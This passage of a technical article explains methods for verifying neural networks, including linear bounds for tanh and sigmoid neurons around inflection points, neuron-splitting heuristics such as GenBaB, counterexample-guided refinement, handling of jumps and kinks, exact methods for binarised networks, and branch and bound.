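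In the same paper, Fatnassi and colleagues report faster and tighter bounds than alpha-CROWN's on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The researchers estimated the true output ranges from 100,000 sampled inputs and compared both methods' bounds with these estimates. Samples can miss the extremes, so the bounds may be closer to the true ranges than the comparison suggests.

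### Training a network to have tight bounds

Ordinary training does not favour weights that are easy to analyse. Mirman and colleagues report that for normally trained networks, incomplete methods can verify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Training with interval bound propagation computes an output range for a small box around each training example and penalises the worst output in that range, so it favours weights that keep the computed ranges narrow. Such training reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method that Mirman and colleagues cited in 2021 gave a correct answer with a guarantee for 60.5% of images, while the best ordinary networks classified over 95% correctly without a guarantee. The difference overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, since a certified network can also be right about images for which it has no guarantee. A network with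 narrow computed ranges can still have a steep slope. The flat-topped three-point network is much easier to verify with interval arithmetic than 1 − |x|, but its steepest slope is ten times as large.

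## Bounding activation functions around their inflection points

When the range of a tanh or sigmoid neuron includes the inflection point, a poor choice of bounding lines can make the final bound several times too large.

Both functions are S-shaped. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) defines an S-shaped function as a bounded, twice-differentiable function with exactly one inflection point and a slope that is never negative.

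### Tangents and chords

Chords lie below a curve that bends downwards and tangents lie above it, as on [0.5, 0.6] in the previous section. Where the curve bends upwards, the two change places. For a tanh neuron whose weighted sum z lies in [l, u], this gives three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downwards. The chord between its two ends is the lower line, and the tangent at any point of the range can be the upper line.
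- If u ≤ 0, the curve bends upwards, so the chord is the upper line and any tangent can be the lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the range straddles the inflection point, and the chord may cross the curve. An upper line can then start at the left end of the curve and touch it again at a point d to the right of zero.

The tangent point d satisfies

(1 − tanh²(d)) · (d − l) = tanh(d) − tanh(l).

The left side is the tangent's rise from l to d, and the right side is the curve's. The equation has no closed-form solution, so a program must find d numerically. If d is less than u, the tangent at any point from d to u is a valid upper line. Otherwise the chord is valid, even though the range straddles zero. For l = −2, d is about 0.770, so the chord lies above the curve on [−2, 0.5] but crosses it on [−2, 2]. The lower line is the mirror image. It starts at the right end and touches the curve at −d, where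 d solves the same equation with −u in place of l.

Numerical error in d must not make the bound invalid. If the search for d stops at 0.76, the tangent there is 0.021 below the curve at z = −2, so it is not an upper bound. The tangent at 0.78 is valid, though slightly looser than necessary. A search that repeatedly halves an interval should therefore return the upper end of its last interval.

DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses a simpler rule that avoids the equation. When the range straddles zero, it takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. It draws both lines with this slope, the lower one through the left end of the curve and the upper one through the right end. The slope of tanh increases up to zero and decreases afterwards, so within the range it is never less than the smaller of the two end slopes. Starting from the left end, the curve therefore rises at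 least as fast as the lower line and never falls below it. The upper line is valid by the same argument, starting from the right end.

### Bounds on the example network

On [−1, 1], both neurons of the example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) have ranges that straddle zero. An upper bound on f needs an upper line for tanh(2x) and a lower line for tanh(x). The table gives the upper bounds for several choices of these lines, rounded up.

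| Lines | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| None (interval arithmetic) | 1.7257 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 1.4431 |
| From an endpoint to a tangent point | 0.6007 |
| Slopes chosen jointly | 0.4083 |
| Slopes chosen jointly, after splitting at x = 0 | 0.3821 |
| True maximum | 0.3003 |

DeepPoly's upper line for tanh(2x) is nearly flat. At x = −1 the line is 0.681 while the curve is −0.964, and this gap causes most of the error in the bound.

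The line from the left end of tanh(2x) touches the curve at 2x = 0.770 and is about 0.199 + 1.163x. The line from the right end of tanh(x) touches at x = −0.458 and is about −0.055 + 0.816x. Subtracting the second from the first gives f(x) ≤ 0.254 + 0.347x. This bound is largest at x = 1.

This bound is higher at x = 1 than at x = −1. Moving the tangent point of the upper line for tanh(2x) to the right flattens the line, which lowers the bound at x = 1 and raises it at x = −1. The best compromise is a tangent at 2x = 1.019, where the line has the same slope as the line for tanh(x), so the difference between the two lines is 0.4083 for every x.

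Splitting the domain at x = 0 puts the inflection point at an endpoint of each range. On [0, 1] the lower line for tanh(x) becomes the chord 0.762x. The tangent to tanh(2x) with the same slope touches the curve at 2x = 1.063 and lies 0.3821 above the chord, which gives the bound on [0, 1]. On [−1, 0] the bound is below 0.005.

### Why the closest line can be the wrong one

The smallest-area criterion that CROWN and DeepPoly apply to ReLU can also rank bounding lines for an S-shaped function. A line's average height over a range is its height at the midpoint, so the upper line with the smallest area between it and the curve is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. For tanh on [−2, 2], this line runs from the left end of the curve to the tangent point and leaves an area of 0.80, compared with 3.29 for DeepPoly's upper line.

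But, as with ReLU, the lines with the smallest area do not always give the best bound on the output. Changing the minus sign in the example to a plus gives the network tanh(2x) + tanh(x), which is largest at x = 1. The smallest-area lines are well above both curves at that point and give an upper bound of 2.2332. DeepPoly's lines touch both curves there and give 1.7257, the exact maximum rounded up. Which line is better depends on the rest of the network, which determines the inputs where the output is large.

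Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found the same effect in a network with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons. They needed to prove that the difference between two outputs is always positive. Smallest-area lines gave a lower bound of −0.079, which is too low to prove this. Tangents at the ends of each range enclosed the curves much less closely but gave a sufficient bound of 0.177. Choosing all the lines together raised the bound to 0.307.

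They also compared three published rules on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet, which uses the smallest-area criterion, certified the largest average input change on 13 networks, and DeepCert did on the other seven. The two differed by less than 3%, so neither was clearly better.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports larger differences between DeepPoly and CROWN in results for eight MNIST networks. CROWN, whose rule for S-shaped functions includes the tangent at the midpoint of the range, proved more images robust on six networks. DeepPoly proved more on two of the four tanh networks, by 38 to 18 and 39 to 24. The DeepPoly figures come from another team's tests, so the choice of bounding lines may not explain the whole difference.

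Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore define tightness for the whole network, calling a choice of lines tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output. Finding such lines is a non-convex problem in general, because the lines in one layer affect the ranges in the next. They solve it in two special cases.

The first case is a network with one hidden layer, where the neurons' ranges come directly from the input box and the bound is a convex function of the slopes. A gradient search, like the one alpha-CROWN uses for ReLU slopes, can therefore approach the best value without getting stuck at a worse one. The joint choice in the example came from such a search.

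The second case is a network in which every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, and each input pushes all first-layer neurons in the same direction. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same corner of the box. The best upper line touches the curve at u, and the best lower line touches it at l. When the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends of a range, these lines are the tangents at those ends. On ranges symmetric about zero, they match DeepPoly's lines.

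The theorem for the second case has limited use. Interval arithmetic is also exact on these networks when each output is bounded separately, because no two neurons need conflicting inputs to reach their maxima. The restriction on the weights also limits what a network can learn. The test networks of this kind classified about 90% of MNIST images correctly but only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

NeWise, which implements these rules, certified a larger average change than its three competitors on each of 22 such sigmoid networks. The largest improvement was 96% over the weakest competitor and 61% over VeriNet. The paper's headline figure of 251% is an increase in the standard deviation of the certified changes across images, not in their average.

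There is no proof that the rule is best for ordinary networks with mixed weights. It certified larger changes on all 11 convolutional networks tested, but on all nine fully connected networks it did 5% to 12% worse than DeepCert and VeriNet. For a small fully connected network, it would be better to optimise the slopes for that network than to use a fixed rule.

### Choosing which neuron to split, and where

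Splitting a neuron's range can tighten a bound when no pair of lines is good enough, but the improvement depends on which neuron's range is split. In the example, splitting only the range of the second neuron, tanh(x), at zero lowers the joint bound from 0.4083 to 0.3821, while splitting only the range of the first, tanh(2x), doesn't change it. The upper line for tanh(2x) already touches the curve at the input that determines the bound, so all the error there comes from the line for tanh(x).

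GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, estimates this effect before each split. The property to prove has the form h(x) > 0, and an initial pass stores linear bounds on every neuron's weighted sum in terms of the network's input. For each candidate neuron and each half of its range, GenBaB then performs three steps:

1. It draws new lines for the half-range and carries the bound on h back to this neuron, reusing the stored lines elsewhere. The result has the form h ≥ A·z + c, where z is the neuron's weighted sum.
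2. It replaces z with its stored lower or upper bound in terms of the input, depending on the sign of A. This skips all the layers in between.
3. It computes the minimum over the input region, which estimates the bound after the split.

A full backward substitution for every candidate would take too long. An earlier score, BaBSR, avoided this by stopping before step 2 and discarding terms that depend on z, which takes even less computation but gives a less accurate estimate.

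The second decision is where to split. A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of zero, so zero is the only sensible place. A smooth curve remains curved after any split, and the midpoint of the range can be a poor choice. For tanh on [−1, 5], the smallest-area lines leave an area of 5.07 between them. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, reduces this to 1.16, while splitting near 1.2 reduces it to 0.61. Splitting at the inflection point, 0, is worse than either, leaving 2.51, because the piece from 0 to 5 still contains both the steep and flat parts of the curve.

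GenBaB measures a split point p by this total area:

P(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dz,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the lines for the left and right pieces. Minimising P for every split would be slow, so GenBaB prepares a table in advance. For functions of one variable, the table covers ranges with ends between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. It takes 49 seconds to compute for a sigmoid network and 112 seconds for a sine network, and occupies 4 megabytes. During verification, the program looks up the nearest stored range, and it uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. An inaccurate entry can't make the proof unsound, because the two pieces cover the whole range wherever the split falls.

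Shi and colleagues tested each part of the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing every pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255. For each network, they kept 100 images that plain CROWN had failed to prove robust and for which an attack had found no counterexample. The table gives the number of these images proved robust, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. A "4×100" network has four layers of 100 neurons each.

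| Network | No splitting | BaBSR score, midpoint | New score, midpoint | New score, table of split points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

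Most of the improvement comes from choosing better neurons to split. For sigmoid and tanh, the table of split points adds at most one verified image, so splitting at the midpoint is usually good enough. The table helps more with sine and GELU, whose curves have more than one inflection point. On the largest GELU network, branching with the new score alone verified slightly fewer images than BaBSR, and adding the table made up the difference.

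Splitting also helped on a benchmark closer to engineering control, in which a network receives the power demands on an electricity grid and proposes how much each plant should generate. The verifier has to show that the plan violates none of the physical constraints, which contain sines, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 cases. GenBaB proved all of the other 22 with splitting, but only 16 without it.

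### Curves with several inflection points

The tangent equation also works for other curves, once we specify which part of the curve the line should touch. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It resembles a smoothed ReLU and has inflection points at ±√2. If the range of z lies entirely on one side of zero, it contains at most one inflection point, and the rules for S-shaped functions apply with little change.

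If the range includes zero, Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line. The chord stays on or above the curve even on a wide range, where the curve bends downwards near both ends, because Φ(z) increases with z. For the lower line, they solve the tangent equation once from each end of the range. The tangent at any point between the two solutions is a valid lower line, so the program can adjust the line's slope to suit the rest of the network.

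A sine neuron's input range may contain several peaks and troughs. Sine repeats every 2π, so the program shifts each end of the range into a standard period and solves the tangent equation there. The valid lower lines vary from a tangent through the curve's left endpoint to a tangent through its right endpoint, with the flat line at −1 in between. When the range covers many periods, hardly any line is better than the flat ones at −1 and 1, which is consistent with the large benefit from splitting the sine networks.

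### Refinement guided by false counterexamples

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bound. Wu and colleagues instead use failed proofs to find where the bounds need tightening, an approach known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their program encloses each S-shaped neuron between two lines and runs a verifier on the enclosed network to look for a violation of the property. If there is none, the property holds. If the verifier finds one, the program compares each neuron's output in that counterexample with the activation function's true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real. If not, the program adds a tighter bound at a neuron where they differ and tries again.

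Take a tanh neuron with range [−2, 2]. The lower line from the right end allows an output of 0.39 at z = 1, although tanh(1) is 0.762. No straight line can pass through the curve at z = 1 and stay below it over the whole range, because the curve bends downwards there. Two line segments can. The left one has slope 0.816 and touches the curve again at −0.458, and the right one is the chord from z = 1 to z = 2, with slope 0.202. Together they form the lower bound

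z ↦ tanh(1) + 0.816(z − 1) if z ≤ 1, and tanh(1) + 0.202(z − 1) if z > 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a false point. They give slope formulas for every position of the false point relative to the inflection point, and in two cases they use a looser slope to avoid a numerical search.

They developed the method for networks that generate altered images, such as photographs with added fog, and pass them to a classifier. The generator's last layer has one sigmoid neuron per output value, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so refining every neuron at the start would overwhelm the verifier. Instead, the program adds at most 30 new bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round. For one pair of networks and slanted MNIST digits, the average certified size of the distortion rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time rose from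 8 to 84 seconds.

They also applied refinement to ordinary sigmoid classifiers, starting from PRIMA, a method that bounds groups of neurons jointly. The number of images proved robust rose from 52 to 65, from 65 to 75 and from 56 to 63 on three networks. On a fourth, with nine layers of 100 neurons, it rose from 57 to 96. But Shi and colleagues attacked this fourth network and found that at most 92 of its 100 test images could be robust. If both teams used the same images, at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong. The refinement procedure has been proved sound on paper, so the most likely cause is an error in the software or the experiment. GenBaB proved 71, 83 and 92 images robust on the first three networks and 62 on the fourth.

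### Inflection points of the network's output

The inflection points of a network's output generally differ from those of its neurons. In the example, both neurons have their only inflection point at x = 0, but the second derivative of the output, 4·tanh″(2x) − tanh″(x), is also zero near x = ±0.942, where the curvatures of the two neurons cancel. A neuron can also have an inflection point where the output has none. The first neuron of tanh(x) + tanh(x − 1) has its inflection point at x = 0, but the output bends upwards there because the second neuron does.

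Splitting neurons at their own inflection points therefore doesn't divide the output into parts that each bend one way. This matters when engineers infer the output's behaviour from tests. If the output bends one way between two test points, its slope only increases or only decreases, so slopes of the same sign at both ends rule out a peak or trough in between. This reasoning fails if there is an inflection point between the tests. The example network has the same slope, −0.279, at x = −1 and x = 1, but its minimum and maximum both lie between those points.

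Interval arithmetic can sometimes prove that a region contains no such inflection point. On [0.6, 0.9], it shows that the example's second derivative lies between −1.34 and −0.014, so the output bends downwards throughout. The slope at 0.6 is negative, so the output must fall from there to 0.9. Its maximum and minimum on the region are therefore its values at the two ends, 0.2967 and 0.2305, apart from rounding. Interval arithmetic applied directly to the output gives the wider range [0.117, 0.410].

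With several inputs, an output surface can bend upwards in one direction and downwards in another, like a saddle, so checking curvature along each input axis separately is not enough. A grid with a curvature bound avoids this problem because its margin is valid whether or not a cell contains an inflection point.

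## Jumps, kinks and very steep transitions

Inflection points can loosen the bounds on a smooth network, but its slope and curvature still have finite bounds. A jump rules out a finite bound on slope, and a kink rules out a finite bound on curvature. A very steep transition leaves both bounds finite but can make them too large to use.

### Where jumps come from

A tanh or ReLU network is continuous, so any jump must come from a different activation function, from the surrounding software or from the function the network has to reproduce.

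| Source of the jump | Value bound | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| Step or sign neurons | Valid | None across a threshold |
| Rounded signals | Valid if it allows for the rounding | Valid only with an added allowance |
| A threshold or "pick the largest" rule after the network | Valid for the scores before the rule | Valid for the scores, not for the decision |
| A switch between several networks | The widest range over all the networks | Valid within each network's region |
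| A jump in the target function | Valid | Valid, but it forces an error near the jump |

The sign function returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of sign neurons, the output jumps by 2|vᵢ| when the input crosses the threshold of neuron i, where vᵢ is that neuron's output weight. The outputs for two inputs differ by at most the sum of the jumps at the thresholds between them, however close together the inputs are.

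Rounding the weights gives another continuous network, so it causes no jumps, and all the earlier methods apply to the new weights. Rounding the signals makes the output change in steps. If the software rounds each of n inputs to the nearest multiple of q, the input vector moves by at most q√n/2, so the outputs at v and z differ by at most K(‖v − z‖ + q√n). Floating-point arithmetic also rounds signals, but usually much more finely.

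For a threshold τ, the decision is certain wherever the bounds on the network's output lie entirely on one side of τ. If the output at a test point is m above τ, the decision stays the same for every input within a distance of less than m/K from that point, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. No method can prove that the decision is constant in a region that contains the decision boundary, because the decision changes there.

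Many classifiers apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, before picking the class with the largest one. *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks* (Grimm, Tollner and colleagues, 2024) leaves softmax out of the analysis because it preserves the order of the scores. The method accepts a class if its lowest score over the input box exceeds the highest score of every other class. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the lowest score of the expected class was 1.434 and the highest competing score was 1.373, so the check narrowly succeeded.

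They also propose a design with one sigmoid output, whose range they divide into equal bands, one per class. This needs only one minimisation and one maximisation. But the output is continuous, so it cannot move from the first band to the third without crossing the second. The network must therefore return the second class somewhere between any input in the first class and any input in the third.

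When software switches between networks, as ACAS Xu does with its 45 networks, the output can jump. A verifier can calculate an upper limit on this jump by bounding the difference between two neighbouring networks' outputs on their shared boundary.

### The example network with a jump

Replacing tanh(2x) with sign(x) in the example gives the network sign(x) − tanh(x). On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds its output by ±(1 + 0.762) = ±1.762, close to the ±1.726 it gave for the original. The bound is valid because interval arithmetic uses only the range of each neuron. The true output lies between −1 and 1, and it skips all values between −0.238 and 0.238.

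This network has no finite slope bound, because its output jumps from almost −1 just left of x = 0 to 1 at x = 0. Testing cannot establish a bound either, because the average slope keeps growing as the interval shrinks. It is 19 between −0.1 and 0, and 199 between −0.01 and 0.

A grid therefore proves nothing about a cell that may contain a jump. The network step(x − 0.53) − step(x − 0.57) returns 1 between its two thresholds and 0 elsewhere, so all 21 tests at multiples of 0.1 return 0. For the smooth bump g, the slope bound gave a margin of 25, large enough to show that the tests were too sparse. For this network, the slope bound gives no valid finite margin. A program that differentiated the step function would find a slope of zero at every test point and might wrongly report a margin of zero.

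Linear bounds still work because they do not rely on a bound on the slope. On [−1, 1], the line 1 + 0.816x lies above sign(x), and the line −0.055 + 0.816x from the previous section lies below tanh(x). Subtracting the second line from the first gives an upper bound of 1.055 on sign(x) − tanh(x), whose true maximum is 1.

### Continuous networks that are almost as hard

Using tanh(kx) instead of sign(x) makes the network continuous again, but for large k the transition is very narrow. For the network tanh(kx) − tanh(x), the table shows how many equally spaced tests on [−1, 1] would reduce the margin to 0.01. The slope bound is k + 1 and the curvature bound is 0.770(k² + 1), both calculated from the weights.

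| k | Steepest slope | Width of the rise of tanh(kx) from −0.9 to 0.9 | Tests with the slope bound | Tests with the curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.47 | 301 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.29 | 1,101 | 64 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.029 | 10,101 | 622 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.0029 | 100,101 | 6,206 |

With one input, even the last row takes only a moment to compute. With n inputs and similarly steep transitions in every direction, a network ten times steeper requires about 10ⁿ times as many tests. The curvature bound doesn't prevent this growth, because the bound itself rises with the square of k.

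The line 1 + 0.816x also lies above tanh(kx) on [−1, 1] for every positive k, so the upper bound of 1.055 holds for all these networks. The bound is close to the true maximum of 0.995 for k = 1,000 but loose for k = 2. With this method, the steep continuous network is no harder to bound than the discontinuous one.

### Checking a band around the jump

A jump or steep transition often affects only a small part of the domain, so an engineer can bound that part separately. For sign(x) − tanh(x) on a grid with step 0.1, sign(x) is constant on every cell except the one from −0.1 to 0, so the slope bound of tanh, which is 1, is enough on the other cells. On the remaining cell, interval arithmetic allows sign(x) to take any value from −1 to 1 and bounds the output between −1 and 1.100.

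The same procedure works for tanh(1000x), which is constant to far more than ten decimal places when x is at least 0.1 from zero. Recalculating the slope bound for each cell accounts for this flatness automatically. With several inputs, a threshold in the first layer is a plane that passes through many cells. A threshold in a later layer can be a more complicated surface, and a program has to find all the cells that the surface might cross.

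An engineer can also exclude the band from the claim. The software must then detect inputs in the band and handle them another way, for example by keeping the previous decision until the input leaves the band.

### When the target function jumps

Suppose a target function jumps from a to a + J at some point, and a continuous network has the value y there. Just before the jump the network's error is close to |y − a|, and just after it the error is close to |y − a − J|. These two distances add up to at least J, so one of them is at least J/2, and more neurons or training cannot reduce the worst error below that.

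As with a steep reference function, the slope bound K determines how wide the region of large error must be. To stay within e of the target on both sides of a band of width w, the output must change by at least J − 2e across the band, and it can change by at most Kw, so

w ≥ (J − 2e)/K.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) verifies a thermostat network whose output should be either 0 or 15. A continuous network would be wrong by at least 7.5 somewhere near the switching temperature. To stay within 0.5 of the right value outside a 0.1 °C band around that temperature, it would need a slope of at least 140 per degree somewhere in the band. At that slope, a sensor error of 0.01 °C could change the output by 1.4.

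The thermostat network ends with a step function, so it never outputs intermediate values. But if it switches at a slightly wrong temperature, its error between that temperature and the correct one is the full 15. An ordinary error bound is therefore as large for a tiny mistake in the switching point as for a completely wrong controller. A more useful requirement is that the output be correct everywhere outside a stated temperature band. For a continuous network, the engineer can also require the output inside the band to stay between 0 and 15.

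### Kinks and methods that need curvature

Zakrzewski's procedure for value bounds needs only a slope bound, so it works unchanged on ReLU networks. His procedure for error bounds fails on them because it also needs a curvature bound. Grimm and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any analysis that requires a continuous derivative.

Ignoring the kink can produce a false proof. Consider

ReLU(x − 0.52) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.58).

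The output is zero up to x = 0.52, rises to 0.03 at x = 0.55 and returns to zero at x = 0.58. At x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, the output, the slope and the second derivative are all zero. A program that used zero as the curvature bound would wrongly treat the network as flat between these points. The slope bound calculated from the weights is 4, which gives a valid margin of 0.2.

For one input and one hidden layer, the curvature margin has a simple substitute. Between two test points Δ apart, the contribution of a ReLU neuron with input weight w and output weight v departs from a straight line by at most |vw|Δ/4, and only if the neuron's kink lies between them. In the example this gives a margin of 0.1, and zero in every cell without a kink. Adding the three kinks to the test points makes the bound exact, because the network is then linear between neighbouring test points.

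With several inputs, engineers might prefer to replace ReLU with a smooth function. Grimm and colleagues continue earlier work that trained a network with ReLU and then replaced it with a "modified ReLU" for the analysis. They describe this function as continuously differentiable, but their printed formula, (√(x²) + x)/2, is ReLU itself, since √(x²) = |x|, so using it leaves every output unchanged and keeps the kink.

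A small positive constant ε would make the function smooth:

(√(x² + ε²) + x)/2.

This exceeds ReLU by at most ε/2 and has curvature of at most 1/(2ε), so halving the error doubles the curvature. For a single neuron with weights of 1, the curvature margin and the replacement error add up to Δ²/(16ε) + ε/2. The best choice of ε reduces this sum to about 0.35Δ, compared with 0.5Δ from the slope bound. Smoothing therefore improves the margin slightly, but the margin still shrinks only in proportion to the step.

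Training the network with a smooth function from the start avoids the replacement error. Grimm and colleagues do this with Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, and then use a numerical solver to find the smallest and largest scores. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons that classifies iris flowers, the solver returned infinite or extremely large values. The solver had failed, because a continuous network has a finite minimum and maximum on a closed box. Grimm and colleagues instead conclude that the network cannot be verified and suggest that it may have had too little training data, but the values are not evidence for either claim. Even a finite answer proves a claim only if the solver guarantees that no lower minimum or higher maximum exists.

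### Treating each linear piece separately

Once a verifier has fixed which side of its kink each ReLU neuron is on, the whole network is linear, and each choice adds a linear condition on the input. The verifier can then search for a counterexample by solving a linear program, which can be done efficiently. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recall that this argument places the problem in NP, because a correct guess of the sides can be checked quickly. Without a guess, the verifier may have to solve up to 2ᵖ linear programs for a network with p ReLU neurons.

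Solvers for mixed-integer programs organise this search with a yes-or-no variable a for each neuron. If the weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Neurons whose range does not include the kink need no such variable. *SART* (2026) rewrites ReLU using absolute values and the signs of the weights, so that the encoding needs fewer than one of these variables per undecided neuron.

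Antal and colleagues split sets of values instead. They represent each set as a star, which contains every point formed by adding to a centre a combination of fixed directions whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. If a star crosses a ReLU kink, they cut it in two and set the neuron's output to zero on the negative part. At a step threshold, they cut it the same way and assign one constant output to each part. The number of stars can double at every neuron, so they also offer a faster method that keeps a single, larger star.

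The exact method refuted the claim that a thermostat network turns the heater off whenever the heater is on and the temperature is between 22 and 23 °C. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. The analysis found two sets of inputs for which the network keeps the heater on, and all the counterexamples can be constructed from these sets.

On eight networks that control hovering drones, with two claims each, the exact method proved nine of the 16 claims, found three false, and did not finish the other four within 48 hours. Its completed runs took between 0.1 seconds and 44 minutes to compute the output sets. The faster method took at most 66 seconds but proved none of the claims.

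The two methods differed less on a classifier that distinguishes rocks from metal cylinders by sonar. It has 60 inputs, a hidden layer of 60 ReLU neurons and a step function at the end. For changes of up to 0.001 in each input, both methods proved that the answer stays the same around all four test points, each in under four seconds. For changes of up to 0.01, the exact method proved this for two points and disproved it for the other two, taking between 4 and 206 seconds per point. The faster method took less than half a second per point but proved it for only one of the two points where the exact method had.

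### Exact methods for sign neurons

Splitting a sign neuron at zero fixes its output at −1 or 1. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) added this split to Marabou, a verifier based on Reluplex. A linear program cannot express the strict condition b < 0, where b is the neuron's weighted sum, so they use b ≤ −ε with a small positive ε. Inputs with b between −ε and 0 go unchecked, and the method is sound only if ε is small enough. Using b ≤ 0 would cover these inputs but could produce a false counterexample where b is exactly zero.

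To avoid some splits, Marabou can enclose the sign function in a trapezoid. If b lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − 2b/l and y ≥ 2b/u − 1.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2) on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2, and the trapezoids raise it to −8/9. The true minimum is 0, because the first neuron is negative only below −1/3 and the second only above 1/2, so they are never both negative. Splitting both neurons would give the exact minimum.

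*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) replaces the trapezoids with polynomial conditions and solves a semidefinite program. For example, y = sign(b) satisfies y² = 1 and yb ≥ 0. The paper reports bounds up to 55% more accurate than those from linear relaxations. It also reports average speed-ups of 4.5 times when the change to each pixel is limited and 11.4 times when the total distance of the change is limited.

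Amir and colleagues tested Marabou on binarised networks, which store most weights and signals as single bits. One was an MNIST classifier with 220 neurons in six blocks. With a limit of 5,000 seconds on eight processor cores, Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries, against 218 when it split the input ranges instead of the neurons. But half of these queries allowed pixel changes at least as large as the full brightness range, so the total is weak evidence of how well Marabou handles queries about small changes.

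They also tested a network that combined binarised and ordinary layers to classify images of clothing. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries, each within two hours. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average, while the 65 counterexamples took about 22 minutes.

### Binarised networks as counting problems

If all the weights are −1 or 1 and all the signals are 0 or 1, whether a neuron is on depends only on how many simple statements about its inputs are true. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0 holds when at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is off" and "x₃ is on" are true. If a neuron with this condition is on and one statement is false, the other two must be true. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, can use such deductions to eliminate many cases at once.

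Early methods translated every count into elementary logical conditions, which made the problem very large. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) made it smaller by factoring out the parts that neurons' counts had in common. One test searched for an input that would make an MNIST network with 784 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons give two digits a high score at the same time. The search found one in about 11 minutes with factoring, but had not finished after 90 minutes without it.

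Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built the counting rules into the solver. They report exact verification 338 to 2,441 times faster than for real-valued networks of the same architecture, with similar proven robustness in most cases. The speedup is not due to the solver alone, because the binarised networks were also trained to be easy to verify and their inputs were rounded. If the rounding step is twice the permitted change, each pixel usually has at most two possible values after rounding. Binarised networks can be less accurate, and a small one trained on CIFAR-10 without defence against attacks classified only about 55% of images correctly.

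A solver can contain programming errors, so Yang, Tan and colleagues designed one that writes out a proof for a separate program to check. They describe it in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025). They obtained checked proofs for 99% of the benchmark queries that had no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier approach, and were nine times faster. While developing the checker, they found and corrected an error in their solver. They can also estimate how many inputs violate a claim, with checked results for 86% of queries of this kind.

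Networks with several bits per signal are harder to express as counts. Amir and colleagues cite an earlier result that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which would probably make it harder than the NP-complete problem for real-valued networks. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to claims about individual bits, which the earlier result allowed, rather than to quantisation. But their own results show that such claims are not enough to cause it. Even with them, the problem is NP-complete when the network's numerical precision is fixed, and the PSPACE-hardness result applies when the precision is a separate part of the problem. With fixed precision, verifying claims made up of linear inequalities, such as limits on the output, is also NP-complete, so rounding does not change the problem's worst-case complexity class.

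## Covering the whole input space by splitting it

Branch and bound divides the domain only where a proof still fails, which avoids the wasted tests of a uniform grid. It can use any of the bounds described so far.

### The branch-and-bound loop

To check a claim such as f(x) ≤ M over a box, a program keeps a list of open regions, which at first contains only the whole box. It then repeats these steps:

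1. Take a region off the list and compute an upper bound on the output there.
2. If the bound is at most M, record the region as proved.
3. Otherwise, run the network at one or more points in the region, such as its centre. If an output exceeds M, return that input as a counterexample.
4. If no test fails, split the region in two and add both halves to the list.

When the list is empty, the proved regions cover the box, so the claim holds everywhere in it. If time runs out first, the program can still report which regions it has proved and what share of the box is unresolved.

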